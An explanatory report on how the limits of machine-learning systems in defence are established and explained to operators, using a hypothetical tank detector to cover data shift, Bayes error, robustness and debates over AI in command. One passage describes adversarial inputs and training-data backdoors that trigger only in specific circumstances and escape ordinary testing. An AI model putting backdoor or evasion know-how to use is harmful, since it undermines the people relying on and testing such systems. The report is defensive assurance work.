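# The limits of machine-learning systems deployed in defence: how they are established and how operators are told of them

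## Learned systems in military use and the question of their limits

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a person writing it. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the research arm of Britain's Ministry of Defence. Its *AI, Data Science and Machine Learning* lists object classification, tracking and audio recognition among the common tasks. Armed forces want all of these, but they also want to know when the results will be wrong. More data or better engineering can remove some errors but not others, and a soldier who acts on the output has to know which errors to expect, and where.

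In service, a trained model takes its input from a camera or a radio receiver, runs on a particular processor inside other software, and passes its results to people. The deployed system is all of these together, and its limits can differ from those of the model in the laboratory.

Armed forces already use machine-learning systems. SAPIENT, a British scheme for networks of sensors, puts AI on the sensors and merges their reports, which reduces the work of the people watching them. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that keeps a list of British military AI programmes, says SAPIENT is widely used in defences against drones. The British Army has deployed AI designed around how its soldiers train to operate, an early step towards what Dstl's *AI and data science* calls command and control at machine speed. Ukraine holds a large store of drone imagery for training and evaluating models. The Ministry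 of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* announced a British competition, opened in September 2026, that will give up to 12 companies access to that store to build models for drone swarms.

### Training, testing and what a score means

Suppose an army wants software that flags tanks in pictures taken from a drone. Engineers collect pictures of tanks and of other vehicles, such as lorries and tractors, and people label each one. The model is a formula that uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the pixels of a picture into a score between 0 and 1. A training program feeds in a labelled picture, uses a loss function to measure how far the score is from the label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the scores mostly agree with the labels, and the engineers choose a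 threshold above which the software flags a vehicle as a tank.

A learned system is trained to recognise tanks from examples, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. For this reason, Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide from 2021, describes training data as a partial statement of the requirement. If the examples contain no tank under a camouflage net, the requirement omits that case, and the engineers may not notice.

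Close agreement with the training labels is weak evidence that a model will work on new data. Every set of measurements contains noise and chance features, and a model can fit these along with the underlying pattern. In overfitting, as Real World Data Science (2024) describes it, the more perfectly a model matches one noisy dataset, the worse it fits another. Engineers therefore divide their examples before they start. The usual split, according to University of Cambridge teaching material, is into training data to set the parameters, development data to help compare versions, and test data held back until the end. Dstl compares testing on the training data to handing a student the exam paper together with the answers. The opposite mistake is to test a model on data unrelated to what it was trained to do.

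The engineers test the invented detector on pictures they have held back, which show 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, all in summer. It flags 90 of the tanks and wrongly flags 2 of the other vehicles. It is therefore right about 188 of the 200 vehicles, or 94%, and 90 of its 92 flags are correct, or about 98%. A supplier could truthfully print either figure in a brochure.

What the truth covers is narrow. Write *f* for the detector, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label, and P for the source of the test pictures, here summer scenes with tanks and other vehicles in equal number. The quantity the army cares about is the probability of error on pictures from that source:

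R_P(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ y, when (x, y) comes from P.

The test estimates this probability from the share of errors, which was 12 out of 200, or 6%. With more test pictures drawn independently from P, the estimate converges to R_P(f). In January, the drone photographs snow, and its pictures come from another source, Q. The 200 test pictures came from P, so the test sets no upper limit on the winter error rate unless someone can justify an assumption relating Q to P. Data shift is any difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the data the model receives in use. Researchers classify it by what has changed. The 98% figure also depends on the mix of vehicles. On a road with few tanks and many lorries, a larger share of the flags would fall on lorries, even if the detector stayed the same.

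Dstl's guide says that the number of test inputs an algorithm classifies correctly gives confidence in its performance on that data, but may give no insight into when and how it will fail on operational data. The guide adds that different errors have different consequences. If the system misses a tank, a crew may drive towards it and be killed, while a false detection may lead to a missile being fired at a farmer. Lowering the detection threshold reduces missed targets but increases false detections, so an army that asks only for "accuracy" lets the supplier decide the balance between them.

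### The conditions of use and the people who answer for them

If a score holds only under certain conditions, someone has to write those conditions down. An operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving, is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and in which tests have shown acceptable performance. For the invented detector, an ODD might name the season, the light, the height of the drone, the model of camera, the terrain and the kinds of vehicle. If the designers intend the detector for use all year but have evidence only from summer, the ODD covers only summer.

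Dstl asks developers to record a system's intended operating environment in its assurance case, which is the structured argument and evidence for trusting the system. It also asks for ways to detect when the system is used outside that environment and to keep people safe when that happens, though it acknowledges that both may be difficult. In its guide, Dstl gives the example of a vehicle designed for American interstates, which may not cope with British country roads.

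The guide also classifies inputs. The input domain contains everything the software can accept, most of which is meaningless for the task. The operational domain is the part that the algorithm should expect in use. It includes a failure domain, such as pictures from a faulty camera, and an adversarial domain, made up of inputs that may arrive during a deliberate attack. An ODD that lists only conditions such as weather, season and terrain can therefore miss important differences in the data. Even when an army meets every stated condition, a cracked lens or a painted decoy can produce pictures unlike any used to test the detector.

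The operator and the risk owner depend on the ODD in different ways. The operator, such as a drone pilot or an analyst with a queue of flagged images, uses the system's output during a task. The operator may have seconds to decide whether to believe a flag, and Dstl calls it unfair and unsafe to expect instant reactions in a confusing situation. The risk owner is formally accountable for accepting the risks of using the system and decides, usually well before any mission, whether missing ten tanks in a hundred is tolerable and for what purpose. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, sets out duties for those accountable.

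The risk owner needs to know the exposure, which the operator can mostly ignore. Dstl defines risk by the likelihood of a failure and its consequences, and notes that the total risk grows with the number of systems and the time they run. Suppose a drone with the invented detector passes over 500 civilian vehicles in a day. If the rate from the test holds, it raises about 10 false flags, and fifty such drones raise about 500. Each pilot can still manage to check about 10 flags, but the risk owner has accepted several hundred chances a day of a serious mistake.

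### What deployment adds

The detector on a drone may differ from the one that passed the test. Training takes far more computing power than a small aircraft can carry, so engineers compress the model before installing it. They may prune it, which means deleting parameters that contribute little, or quantise it, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits. Going from 32 binary digits to 8 leaves only 256 possible values for each parameter, which can push an image's score from just above the detection threshold to just below it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge*, a 2024 call for research from Britain's national institute for AI and data science, warns that such methods often reduce performance. It also reports mixed evidence on whether quantised models resist attack better or worse than the originals. Dstl recommends running most or all tests on the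 operational hardware, and testing again after any change to data, algorithm or hardware. Those tests should also measure speed, because a correct decision to avoid an obstacle is useless if it comes too late.

Radio links fail, and enemies jam them. The Ministry of Defence hopes its competition will produce models that keep a swarm working when communications degrade or satellite navigation is unavailable, "always with appropriate human involvement". Those two aims are in tension, because an operator needs a working link to look at the picture that the detector flagged. When the link is down, most of the human judgement has to come earlier, when somebody chooses the task and the area, and it depends on what that person believed about the detector's limits. A broken link also stops engineers from collecting pictures to check whether performance has slipped, and from sending a corrected model.

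Dstl names the lack of military datasets for tasks such as target recognition as one of the major challenges for suppliers. In response, it ran a trial with tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and armoured personnel carriers in five areas of its range around Salisbury Plain. Five companies, among them Thales and MBDA, recorded the vehicles with visible-light and infrared equipment against different backgrounds, and with camouflage and obscurants such as smoke, according to Defence Online. The trial was careful, but it covered only one part of southern England.

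Ukraine's store is much larger. The Ministry of Defence counts over 6 million detections of objects, including tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed attack drones, from daylight and thermal sensors. A drone that films one tank for a minute can produce many detections, so the number of separate vehicles and scenes may be far lower. The ministry also requires proposals to suit both Ukrainian and British needs, and the uses it has in mind for swarms include hunting submarines in the North Atlantic. Images of a land war cannot show how well a model would perform that task.

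Sensors and missions change as well. The UDRC's *Track 3 Deep Neural Networks and Machine Learning methods*, a research plan from a British university consortium on defence signal processing, describes most defence imaging as noisy and of low quality, which widens the gap between the data a model learned from and the data it must handle. One response is to update models quickly. Edwards Air Force Base's *US, UK partnership demonstrates artificial intelligence technology* reports that in November 2022 the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Dstl flew drones on Salisbury Plain with a set of AI tools that adapts to new data sources, aircraft and locations. But each update produces a new model, and under Dstl's rule on retesting the old score no longer applies to it.

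The opponent also adapts. DAIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Contested Multi-Domain Coalition Operations*, from a research alliance between Britain and the United States, describes operations in which adversaries change their tactics and the civilian population changes its behaviour. A tank crew that learns what the detector misses will deliberately do more of it. An enemy can also craft an adversarial input, which is deliberately altered to make the model err. Dstl notes that changes too small for a person to notice can be enough. It also warns of backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with a small part of the training data. A backdoor alters the model's behaviour only in very specific circumstances, so ordinary test pictures are unlikely to reveal it.

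### Where the question comes from

Defence agencies were asking about the limits of machine learning before most of these systems existed. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a programme on the subject. DARPA's *Fundamental Limits of Learning* said that researchers lacked a theory relating data, tasks, resources and measures of performance, and so could not tell which tasks suit machines.

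In Britain, an official programme took up the question in July 2022, when Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute launched the AI Research Centre for Defence (ARC-D). Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) lists "understanding the limits of AI models" as one of six example subjects, alongside learning from few examples, war gaming, the management of multiple sensors, human-centric AI, and ethics. Funding came through the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, and Dstl expected at least five to eight new academic posts. ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* used an earlier name for the centre.

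By June 2025 the Alan Turing Institute (2025) was recruiting for a Defence Artificial Intelligence Research (DARe) centre. It is reasonable to infer that DARe is ARC-D under a new name, because the two have the same host, similar names and overlapping subjects, and the institute's advertisement for a DARe post in summer 2026 still made the appointment subject to a Dstl check.

The centre is active, but its institute has had a difficult few years. In 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommends a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, which should favour DARe. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported "positive progress"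 on 30 November 2026.

The limits of models no longer appear by name among DARe's fields, which the Alan Turing Institute listed in July 2026 as future sensing, space systems, human-machine teaming, synthetic environments and edge AI (AI that runs on the device itself). Some projects still study them. According to the institute, DARe's radio-frequency team investigates how academic methods perform in real situations and what drawbacks they have, in projects that last a year or two and have a high risk of failure. The institute also leads a new £1 million project on intelligence analysis with four partner universities, and in July 2026 it was advertising a research post on the project that would sit mainly within DARe. The project's premise is that existing tools neglect the representation of uncertainty. In an undated *Call for proposals*, the institute invited outside experts to help write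 a report on the vulnerabilities of machine-learning models in defence, to guide DARe's choice of research. The institute's wider security call of 2024 was closest to the original wording. In that call, the institute wanted a theorist to lead each project, valued analytical solutions above experimental results, and encouraged applicants to report the dead ends that it said academics normally leave out.

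## What makes a limit fundamental

The invented tank detector was wrong about 12 of its 200 test pictures. With more training pictures or a better model, it might have got some of those right. In others, the vehicle may be so small and blurred that the pixels fit a lorry as well as a tank, and no software can recover the missing detail. An army that confuses the two kinds of error may spend years paying for impossible improvements, or abandon a system that another month's work would have fixed.

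A present weakness is error that more data or a better model would remove under the same conditions. A fundamental limit is a floor under the error of every model, including models nobody has built yet, and it holds only under stated assumptions. It has this form:

for every model f in the class F, if the assumptions A hold, then R(f) ≥ b.

Here R(f) is again the probability of error, and b is the floor. One better model is enough to prove that an error was a weakness. Proving a limit requires an argument that covers all models, because even after a hundred have failed, the next one might succeed.

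A model with a high test score can still have a weakness. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model built to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and healthy patients came from two collections, and the model learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the space above the patient's shoulders. It did very well in testing and less well on new data. Nothing about lungs or X-rays makes this error unavoidable, and engineers could probably remove it by taking both groups of patients from the same hospitals.

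### Five kinds of limit

A camera's pictures limit how accurate any model that uses them can be. Let η(x) be the probability that picture x shows a tank, given everything in the picture. The best possible rule answers "tank" when η(x) is above one half, and it is wrong with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. The average of this error probability over all pictures is the Bayes error, R\*, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach using those pictures. If a tenth of the pictures fit a tank and a lorry equally well and the rest are unambiguous, R\* is 5%, because the best rule is wrong on half of the ambiguous pictures on average. Adding a second sensor can lower R\* but cannot raise it, because a classifier does not have to use the extra reading.

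**Training data.** In practice, engineers do not know η(x) and have to learn from *n* labelled examples. Let 𝒫 be the set of data sources they consider possible. A training-data limit is an amount of error above R\* that no learning method can guarantee to avoid on every source in 𝒫. It arises because two sources can produce the same examples but require different answers. Suppose one vehicle in a thousand is of a rare type. The chance that 1,000 independent pictures include none of that type is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, and in that case no method can learn from the data how to label it. With 5,000 pictures the chance falls below 1%. Outside knowledge can also lower this limit. For example, an engineer who has read the vehicle's manual can rule out some of the sources in 𝒫.

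Even unlimited data from today's source, P, may not determine the future source, Q. Let 𝒬 be the set of future sources that nobody can rule out. The limit is the lowest worst-case error over 𝒬 that any model fixed today could achieve. Suppose that a white stripe marks enemy tanks in one possible future and friendly tanks in another. A detector that always treats the stripe as hostile, or always as friendly, is wrong about every striped tank in one of those futures, while a coin toss is wrong half the time in both. No fixed rule has a lower worst-case error than the coin toss. Intelligence about the enemy's markings would shrink 𝒬 and change the limit. Formal impossibility results for changed data also depend on what people assume about P and Q.

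**Resistance to an adversary.** An attacker's budget is the set of changes the attacker can make to an input. Robust error is the probability that at least one change within the budget makes the model err, and the limit is the lowest robust error any model can reach. For example, suppose a detector measures only the heat of a vehicle's engine cover, and every lorry reads 40 degrees and every tank 60. A threshold at 50 separates them perfectly, so the Bayes error is zero. Shifting the reading by up to 5 degrees doesn't help an enemy, but an enemy who can shift it by 10 can make both a lorry and a tank read 50. The detector must give both the same label, so the enemy can cause it to misclassify either every lorry or every tank. If the two are equally common, any detector that uses only this reading has a robust error of at least 50%. The limit depends on the budget, and adding a radar that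 a heater cannot affect would lower it.

Testing can verify only so much about a system, however good the system is. A system that fails each independent trial with probability *p* passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. However many trials are run, a system with a small enough failure rate would probably pass them all, so a clean record never proves that *p* is zero. Passing more trials lowers the highest plausible failure rate, but only for the conditions tested. Verification also depends on whether anyone can tell what the right answer was. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* observes that operators can in principle check a vehicle classifier's answer and have the model retrained if it was wrong, but that language models used for intelligence analysis and planning present a different challenge. Nobody can observe how a battle would have gone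 under a plan that the staff rejected.

### Three hard cases

A tank and a tracked gun can look identical to a camera that is too high to show their barrels. If they produce exactly the same pictures and are equally common, any model that tells them apart using single pictures will be wrong at least half the time. This limit is real, but it depends on the camera and its height. Flying lower would change it, and so might a thermal sensor or a minute of film in which one vehicle turns its turret.

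The mix of vehicles matters too. If only one in ten is a tank, a detector that labels every vehicle a gun is wrong 10% of the time. No rule can achieve a lower error rate, yet this one misses every tank. Vandenburgh gives a medical example in which 2% of patients have a disease and a model that hardly ever reports it is nearly always right. An army that minds a missed tank more than a false alarm should therefore work out the lowest achievable weighted error, with missed tanks counted more heavily, as well as the lowest error rate.

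Suppose the summer detector's error rises from 6% to 20% in snow. Some of that rise may be a weakness, which engineers can fix by photographing vehicles in January and retraining. Some may remain because, as *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) points out, changed conditions can make a task inherently harder, so that even a theoretically optimal system does worse. Snow, for example, can bury tracks and wheels. If a retrained model reaches 9% in winter, at least 11 of the 14 extra percentage points were weakness. The other three may come from the snow or from a model that is still not good enough, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes. The diagnosis also depends on when it is made. In October, before anyone had photographed vehicles in snow, the army faced a limit of future conditions.

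A model that engineers have shrunk to fit a drone's processor is harder to classify. If its error is 9% where the full model's was 6% on the same pictures, the camera cannot explain the difference. A memory of *B* bits can hold at most 2 to the power *B* different models, and the best of those may be worse than the best model on a large computer. The error of that best small model is a true lower limit for the processor, and it comes from restricting the class F, which none of the five kinds does. The drone's model may not have reached that limit, because pruning and quantising a large model produce only one of many possible small models, and one trained another way may do better. A supplier who calls the extra three points of error unavoidable needs to name the processor and give a reason to think that no other model of that size would remove them.

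### Estimating the Bayes error

Whether the last few points of error are a limit of measurement depends on the Bayes error R\*, which nobody can compute directly because η(x) is unknown. Any tested model gives an upper bound on R\*. If a detector's true error is 6%, the Bayes error is at most 6%, and the only uncertainty comes from estimating that true error with a limited number of test pictures. A lower bound on R\* is much harder to prove.

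One classical method gives each new picture the label of the most similar labelled picture. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with two classes and unlimited examples, this rule's error is at most 2R\*(1 − R\*), where R\* is the Bayes error. If the rule's error settled at 10%, the Bayes error would have to lie between about 5.3% and 10%. A realistic collection is finite, so the most similar picture may not be very similar, which inflates the rule's error and makes the calculated lower bound too high.

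Another method estimates the lowest achievable error from soft labels, which are probabilities in place of a plain yes or no. If 7 of 10 analysts say a picture shows a tank, its soft label is 0.7 and the best guess would be wrong 30% of the time. The estimate is the average of these error rates over many pictures. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) extends this approach and notes that it can work without the original data, which is useful in medicine, where records are private. It could also suit armed forces that will share labels but not imagery.

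The estimate can be too low or too high. If a picture is perfectly ambiguous, the true figure is 50%. With one analyst, the label is always 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero. Three analysts will sometimes agree by chance, so the estimate averages 25%. With ten, it averages about 38%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* describes an earlier mathematical bound on this bias as too large to help at practical sample sizes. Cautious labellers make the estimate too high. An analyst who writes 0.7 for a perfectly clear tank raises the estimated error for that picture from zero to 30%, and using such labels uncorrected can give an unreasonably high Bayes error.

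Disagreement among analysts measures what people can see, but a model may find a pattern in the pixels that they all miss. If someone estimates R\*, the lowest achievable error rate, at 5% and a later model reliably has a 3% error rate on the same source, the estimate was too high. A risk owner who is told that a detector has reached the limit of its camera should ask how the supplier estimated that limit and whose labels it used.

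### Six questions about behaviour

Engineers analysing a particular system usually start from what it does. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), of the engineering company Synoptix, propose six questions to ask wherever a machine passes information to a person, in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They want designers to ask the questions before a failure becomes expensive to fix. The table paraphrases the questions and adds a bad answer for the tank detector.

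| Property | Question | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable is an acceptable response to an input from a given source? | The detector misses 10 tanks in 100. |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses have a persistent pattern? | Most of the missed tanks stand beside trees. |
| Variability | How constant is the response when the same input comes again? | One picture gets a flag today and none tomorrow. |
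| Stability | How much does the output change after a small change to the input? | A slightly darker picture loses its flag. |
| Uncertainty | How does the system treat inputs of differing confidence, and how does it report its own? | A badly blurred vehicle scores 0.99. |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually near the edge of the design domain and just outside it? | Errors multiply at the first frost. |

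A bad answer can come from a weakness, a limit or a choice. Language models vary in their answers because their designers make the output partly random, which is useful for some purposes. Instability is harder to classify. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green when a reading is above 50% and red otherwise, so it flickers when the reading hovers around 50%. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means that the light changes only after the reading has moved some distance past 50%. This fix is not always available for a modern image classifier, where adversarial attacks exploit a similar structure, and Larwood and colleagues cite mathematical work suggesting that some instability may be inevitable.

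In this list, "robustness" refers to conditions near the edge of the ODD, and Jensen and colleagues also use it only for changes that nobody made deliberately. "Robust error", however, concerns deliberate changes, which this list puts under stability. A supplier could therefore honestly call a detector robust after testing it in fog but never against an enemy.

Larwood and colleagues apply the six questions to a hypothetical tool that advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. In one failure, the controller cannot understand a recommendation in time. They identify two possible causes, data at the edge of the ODD and a schedule that keeps changing after small changes in the input. As a result, the controller may begin to ignore the tool or may follow its advice without understanding it. They suggest that a safety margin around the ODD might help, but how to validate an ODD is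 still an open research question. They present the six questions as one "lens" among several and do not claim that the list is complete.

### The argument that machine learning cannot command

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the most sweeping claim of a limit in the military literature, and they make it without a formula. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*), they argue that machine learning has only limited use in command, tactical as well as strategic, and that neither more data nor more computing power will change this.

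The argument depends on the difference between kinds of inference. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, induction generalises from observed cases, and abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. *Creative leaps in theory* gives the example of a shopper who supposes, perhaps wrongly, that someone works in the shop because of how they are dressed. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) separates weak abduction, which produces hypotheses without much commitment, from strong abduction, which picks the best of several. A commander who finds a bridge unguarded has to do both, first thinking of reasons why the enemy might have left it and then acting on one of them.

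Hunter and Bowen's case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. War by its nature demands decisions that rest on abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. The two are not interchangeable, so induction cannot do the work of abduction.
4. Machine learning therefore cannot make command decisions well, however much data or computing power it has.

Their argument concerns "narrow" AI, and they treat general AI as science fiction. They draw on Carl von Clausewitz, the 19th-century Prussian theorist, for the nature of war, and they use the philosophical problem of induction, that past regularities do not guarantee future ones, against machine learning. *Neocentaur*, a Modern War Institute article by two teachers at the US Army War College, gives their definitions of induction as deciding from "predictions drawn from prior observation" and abduction as "deciding in the face of the unknown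 and unknowable". *Neocentaur* also extends the argument to generative AI, on the grounds that models trained on existing knowledge will suppress novel recommendations. James Johnson makes a related argument for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that command in uncertain conditions takes much more than large datasets and inductive logic.

The first premise can be challenged, but it mostly holds. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* contrasts Clausewitz, who saw tactics as an art, with the Swiss officer Antoine-Henri Jomini, who brought it closer to a science, and places American doctrine nearer to Jomini. But a follower of Jomini also has to explain the unguarded bridge. A better objection is that command includes many tasks, and some are plain calculation. *Neocentaur* itself recommends machines for calculating how much time and fuel a brigade needs to reach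 its objective. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that a criticism of one type of military system will not always apply to another, so a claim about all of machine learning has to hold for every type.

It is also unknown whether machines can match human judgement. According to War Room's *Beyond Intuition*, Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras argued in 2024 that human intuition is not indispensable. Their War Room series quotes the decision theorist Herbert Simon, who defined intuition as fast problem-solving by an expert who cannot describe the process behind it. That definition does not exclude machines. However, Military Strategy Magazine has published a warning that defence plans tacitly assume that machines can in principle replicate what people and animals do.

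Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable when no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, and they cite work showing that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* contains such problems. This is a fundamental limit in the strict sense, but it applies to procedures that must be right in every case, whereas a commander needs a good answer to the case at hand. Nobody has shown that human commanders solve undecidable problems either.

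That leaves the second and third premises, where "relies on induction" can describe either how a model is trained or how the trained model handles a new input. Training is broadly inductive, because it sets a model's parameters from examples, but this does not settle how the model then handles a new input. A medical student also learns from cases, and afterwards explains a patient's symptoms by abduction. *The Incalculability of the Generated Text* reports the theorist Luciana Parisi's view that machine learning already uses abduction as well as induction. If the third premise means only that the two forms of inference differ, it is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion requires the stronger premise that a system produced by induction cannot perform abduction.

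Researchers can test whether a model has only memorised its answers. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight language models short stories with the middle missing and asked which of two events better explained the ending. People chose correctly 78.8% of the time, and the models tended to fail on the same stories as people did. On stories that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong, human accuracy was 48.7%, about chance. Arthur argues that models that had memorised the answers would have scored close to 100%. The models' errors are therefore evidence against memorisation, though the stories come from a public dataset and a model could have memorised some of them.

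By November 2026, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) had provided a broader test, of eight language models on 27 sets of abductive problems. On stories from the same dataset that Arthur used, Gemini-3.8-Flash chose the better of two explanations 94% of the time. Models did worse when they had to produce the explanation themselves. GPT-5.6-Luna gave an accepted diagnosis for 62% of a set of written medical cases, and for 66% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

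In one task, which resembles intelligence work, the models received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and named the likely attacker after each turn. They rarely changed their first answer. In war that would be a serious fault, because an enemy can shape the first impression. But the results understate what the strongest systems could do at the time, because most of the models were small or built for speed, and Salimi and colleagues switched off or minimised their built-in reasoning for this task.

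Sceptics can still say that this only looks like abduction. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* takes that view of language models, even though the models can pick the best explanation in such tests. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), an earlier survey by Salimi and others, judged abduction in language models to be "at an early stage". But Hunter and Bowen's 2023 argument requires a permanent weakness, not just a present one. In September 2025, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, listed poor reliability and little capacity for original insight among the failings of AI systems, and credited much of the progress on such failings to greater computing power. If so, computing power has been removing the kind of failing that Hunter and Bowen held it could not fix.

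The dispute therefore depends on the stronger form of the third premise, which the evidence of 2026 counts against. The problem of induction remains, but it applies equally to a general who learned from campaigns and military history. None of these experiments put a model in command against an opponent who was trying to deceive it. A better test would give officers and the strongest current models the same stream of reports, some of them planted, and measure how soon each gives up a wrong explanation.

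## Data shift: what can be guaranteed and what has been measured

Any guarantee about the hypothetical tank detector's error in January depends on how the winter source, Q, differs from the summer source, P. Engineers can predict or correct the error for some differences without labelling any new pictures, but for others unlabelled pictures are not enough, however many they collect.

### Three kinds of change

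A data source determines how often each picture *x* occurs together with each correct label *y*. That joint probability factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Here P(x) is how often picture *x* occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that *y* is its correct label. P(y) is the share of vehicles that belong to class *y*, and P(x | y) describes what vehicles of that class look like. Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes.

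| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | A military case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (changed inputs) | How often each picture occurs | The correct label for each picture | An army moves a detector from desert to jungle. |
| Target shift (changed class frequencies) | The share of each class | What each class looks like | A drone leaves the front line and patrols a road full of lorries. |
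| Concept shift (changed relation of input to label) | The correct label for some pictures | Often the pictures themselves | The enemy captures friendly tanks and drives them, so the label "friendly" becomes wrong. |

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) uses the first two terms in this way. Real deployments mix the types. A move from desert to jungle, for example, changes the background and probably the share of tanks. Separating the types still helps because they need different remedies. Unlabelled pictures can reveal a change of background, and a simple calculation may correct for a change in the mix of vehicles. Captured tanks are harder to correct for, because every picture looks as it did before and only someone who knows who is driving can correct the labels.

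### One tank in a hundred

In its test, the detector flagged 90 of 100 tanks and 2 of 100 other vehicles. Write π for the share of tanks among the vehicles in view. The share of flags that are right is then

0.90π / (0.90π + 0.02(1 − π)).

With equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, π is one half and about 98% of flags are right. Suppose the drone then patrols a road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank. Of every 10,000 vehicles, 100 are tanks, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. Only 90 of its 288 flags are right, or about 31%, although the model has not changed.

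The detector makes 208 mistakes over the same 10,000 vehicles, so its error rate has fallen from 6% to 2.1%. A supplier could truthfully report that accuracy improved on the new road, even though two in three of the flags the operator received there were false.

Engineers who know the new mix of vehicles can raise the detection threshold. For nine in ten flags on this road to be correct, there could be at most 10 false flags alongside the 90 correct ones, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. The higher threshold would also miss some tanks, so the rate would have to be even lower. The original test contained only 100 other vehicles, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1% with any confidence.

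The engineers can estimate the mix from the detector's output. If *q* is the share of vehicles it flags and π is the share that are tanks, then q = 0.90π + 0.02(1 − π), so π = (q − 0.02) / 0.88. On this road the detector flags 2.88% of vehicles, and the formula correctly gives 1% tanks. But the method relies on tanks and lorries looking as they did in the test. If the local lorries are harder to tell from tanks and the false-alarm rate has risen to 2.5%, the formula gives 1.6%, which overstates the number of tanks by more than half.

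### A bound on the error after a shift

When the pictures themselves change, nobody can assume that the detection and false-alarm rates carry over. The standard guarantee for this case comes from Shai Ben-David and others, who published a first version in 2007 and an extended one in 2010. For every model *f* in a class F, such as all networks of a given design,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D(P, Q) + λ.

R_P(f) is the detector's error on the old source, which engineers can measure. D is a divergence, a measure of how far apart the two sources are. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in F, between how often the two models disagree on summer pictures and how often they disagree on winter ones. (Redko and colleagues write it as half the "HΔH-divergence".) The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of summer error and winter error that any single model in F can reach.

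To prove the bound, let *g* be the model that achieves λ. If *f* mislabels a winter picture, then either *g* mislabels it too or the two models disagree. So *f*'s winter error is at most *g*'s winter error plus the rate at which they disagree in winter. That rate exceeds their summer rate of disagreement by at most D. In summer they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their summer rate is at most the sum of their summer errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

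Suppose, as before, that the summer detector's error rises to 20% in snow, and that one all-year model could achieve 6% in summer and 9% in winter. Then λ is at most 15%. Even if D were zero, the bound would guarantee only that the detector's winter error is at most 6% + 15%, or 21%. If D were 10 percentage points, the guaranteed maximum would be 31%. Both limits are correct, but they are of little use to a risk owner who hoped to keep the error below 10%.

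Engineers can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell summer pictures from winter ones. The better the classifier does, the larger D is. But a rich class of models can separate snow from grass perfectly, in which case D is 1 and the bound does not rule out a detector that is wrong every time.

A finite sample adds a penalty that depends on the VC dimension of the model class, the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way. For linear rules on 100 measurements, the VC dimension is 101. With 10,000 unlabelled pictures from each season, the penalty in the theorem that Redko and colleagues give is about 179 percentage points at 95% confidence, though an error rate cannot exceed 100%. A million pictures from each season would reduce the penalty to about 22 points.

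Nobody can determine λ from unlabelled pictures alone, however many they have, because it depends on the correct labels for winter pictures. Anyone with enough of those labels could measure the detector's winter error directly.

### Assumptions that cannot be dropped

Ben-David and others proved in 2010 that, when the new pictures have no labels, assuming covariate shift does not remove the need for both D and λ to be small. Covariate shift means that the pictures may change but the correct label for any given picture does not, since a tank is a tank in any weather. If D and λ are both small, the bound already guarantees a useful result without this assumption. If either may be large, then for any learning method and any number of pictures, there are sources that satisfy the remaining assumptions, including covariate shift, but on which the method has at least a one-in-two chance of producing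 a model that is wrong at least half the time.

If D is large, several models can fit the summer pictures equally well and disagree about the winter ones. One of them may be very accurate in both seasons, which keeps λ small, but the summer labels are not enough to identify it.

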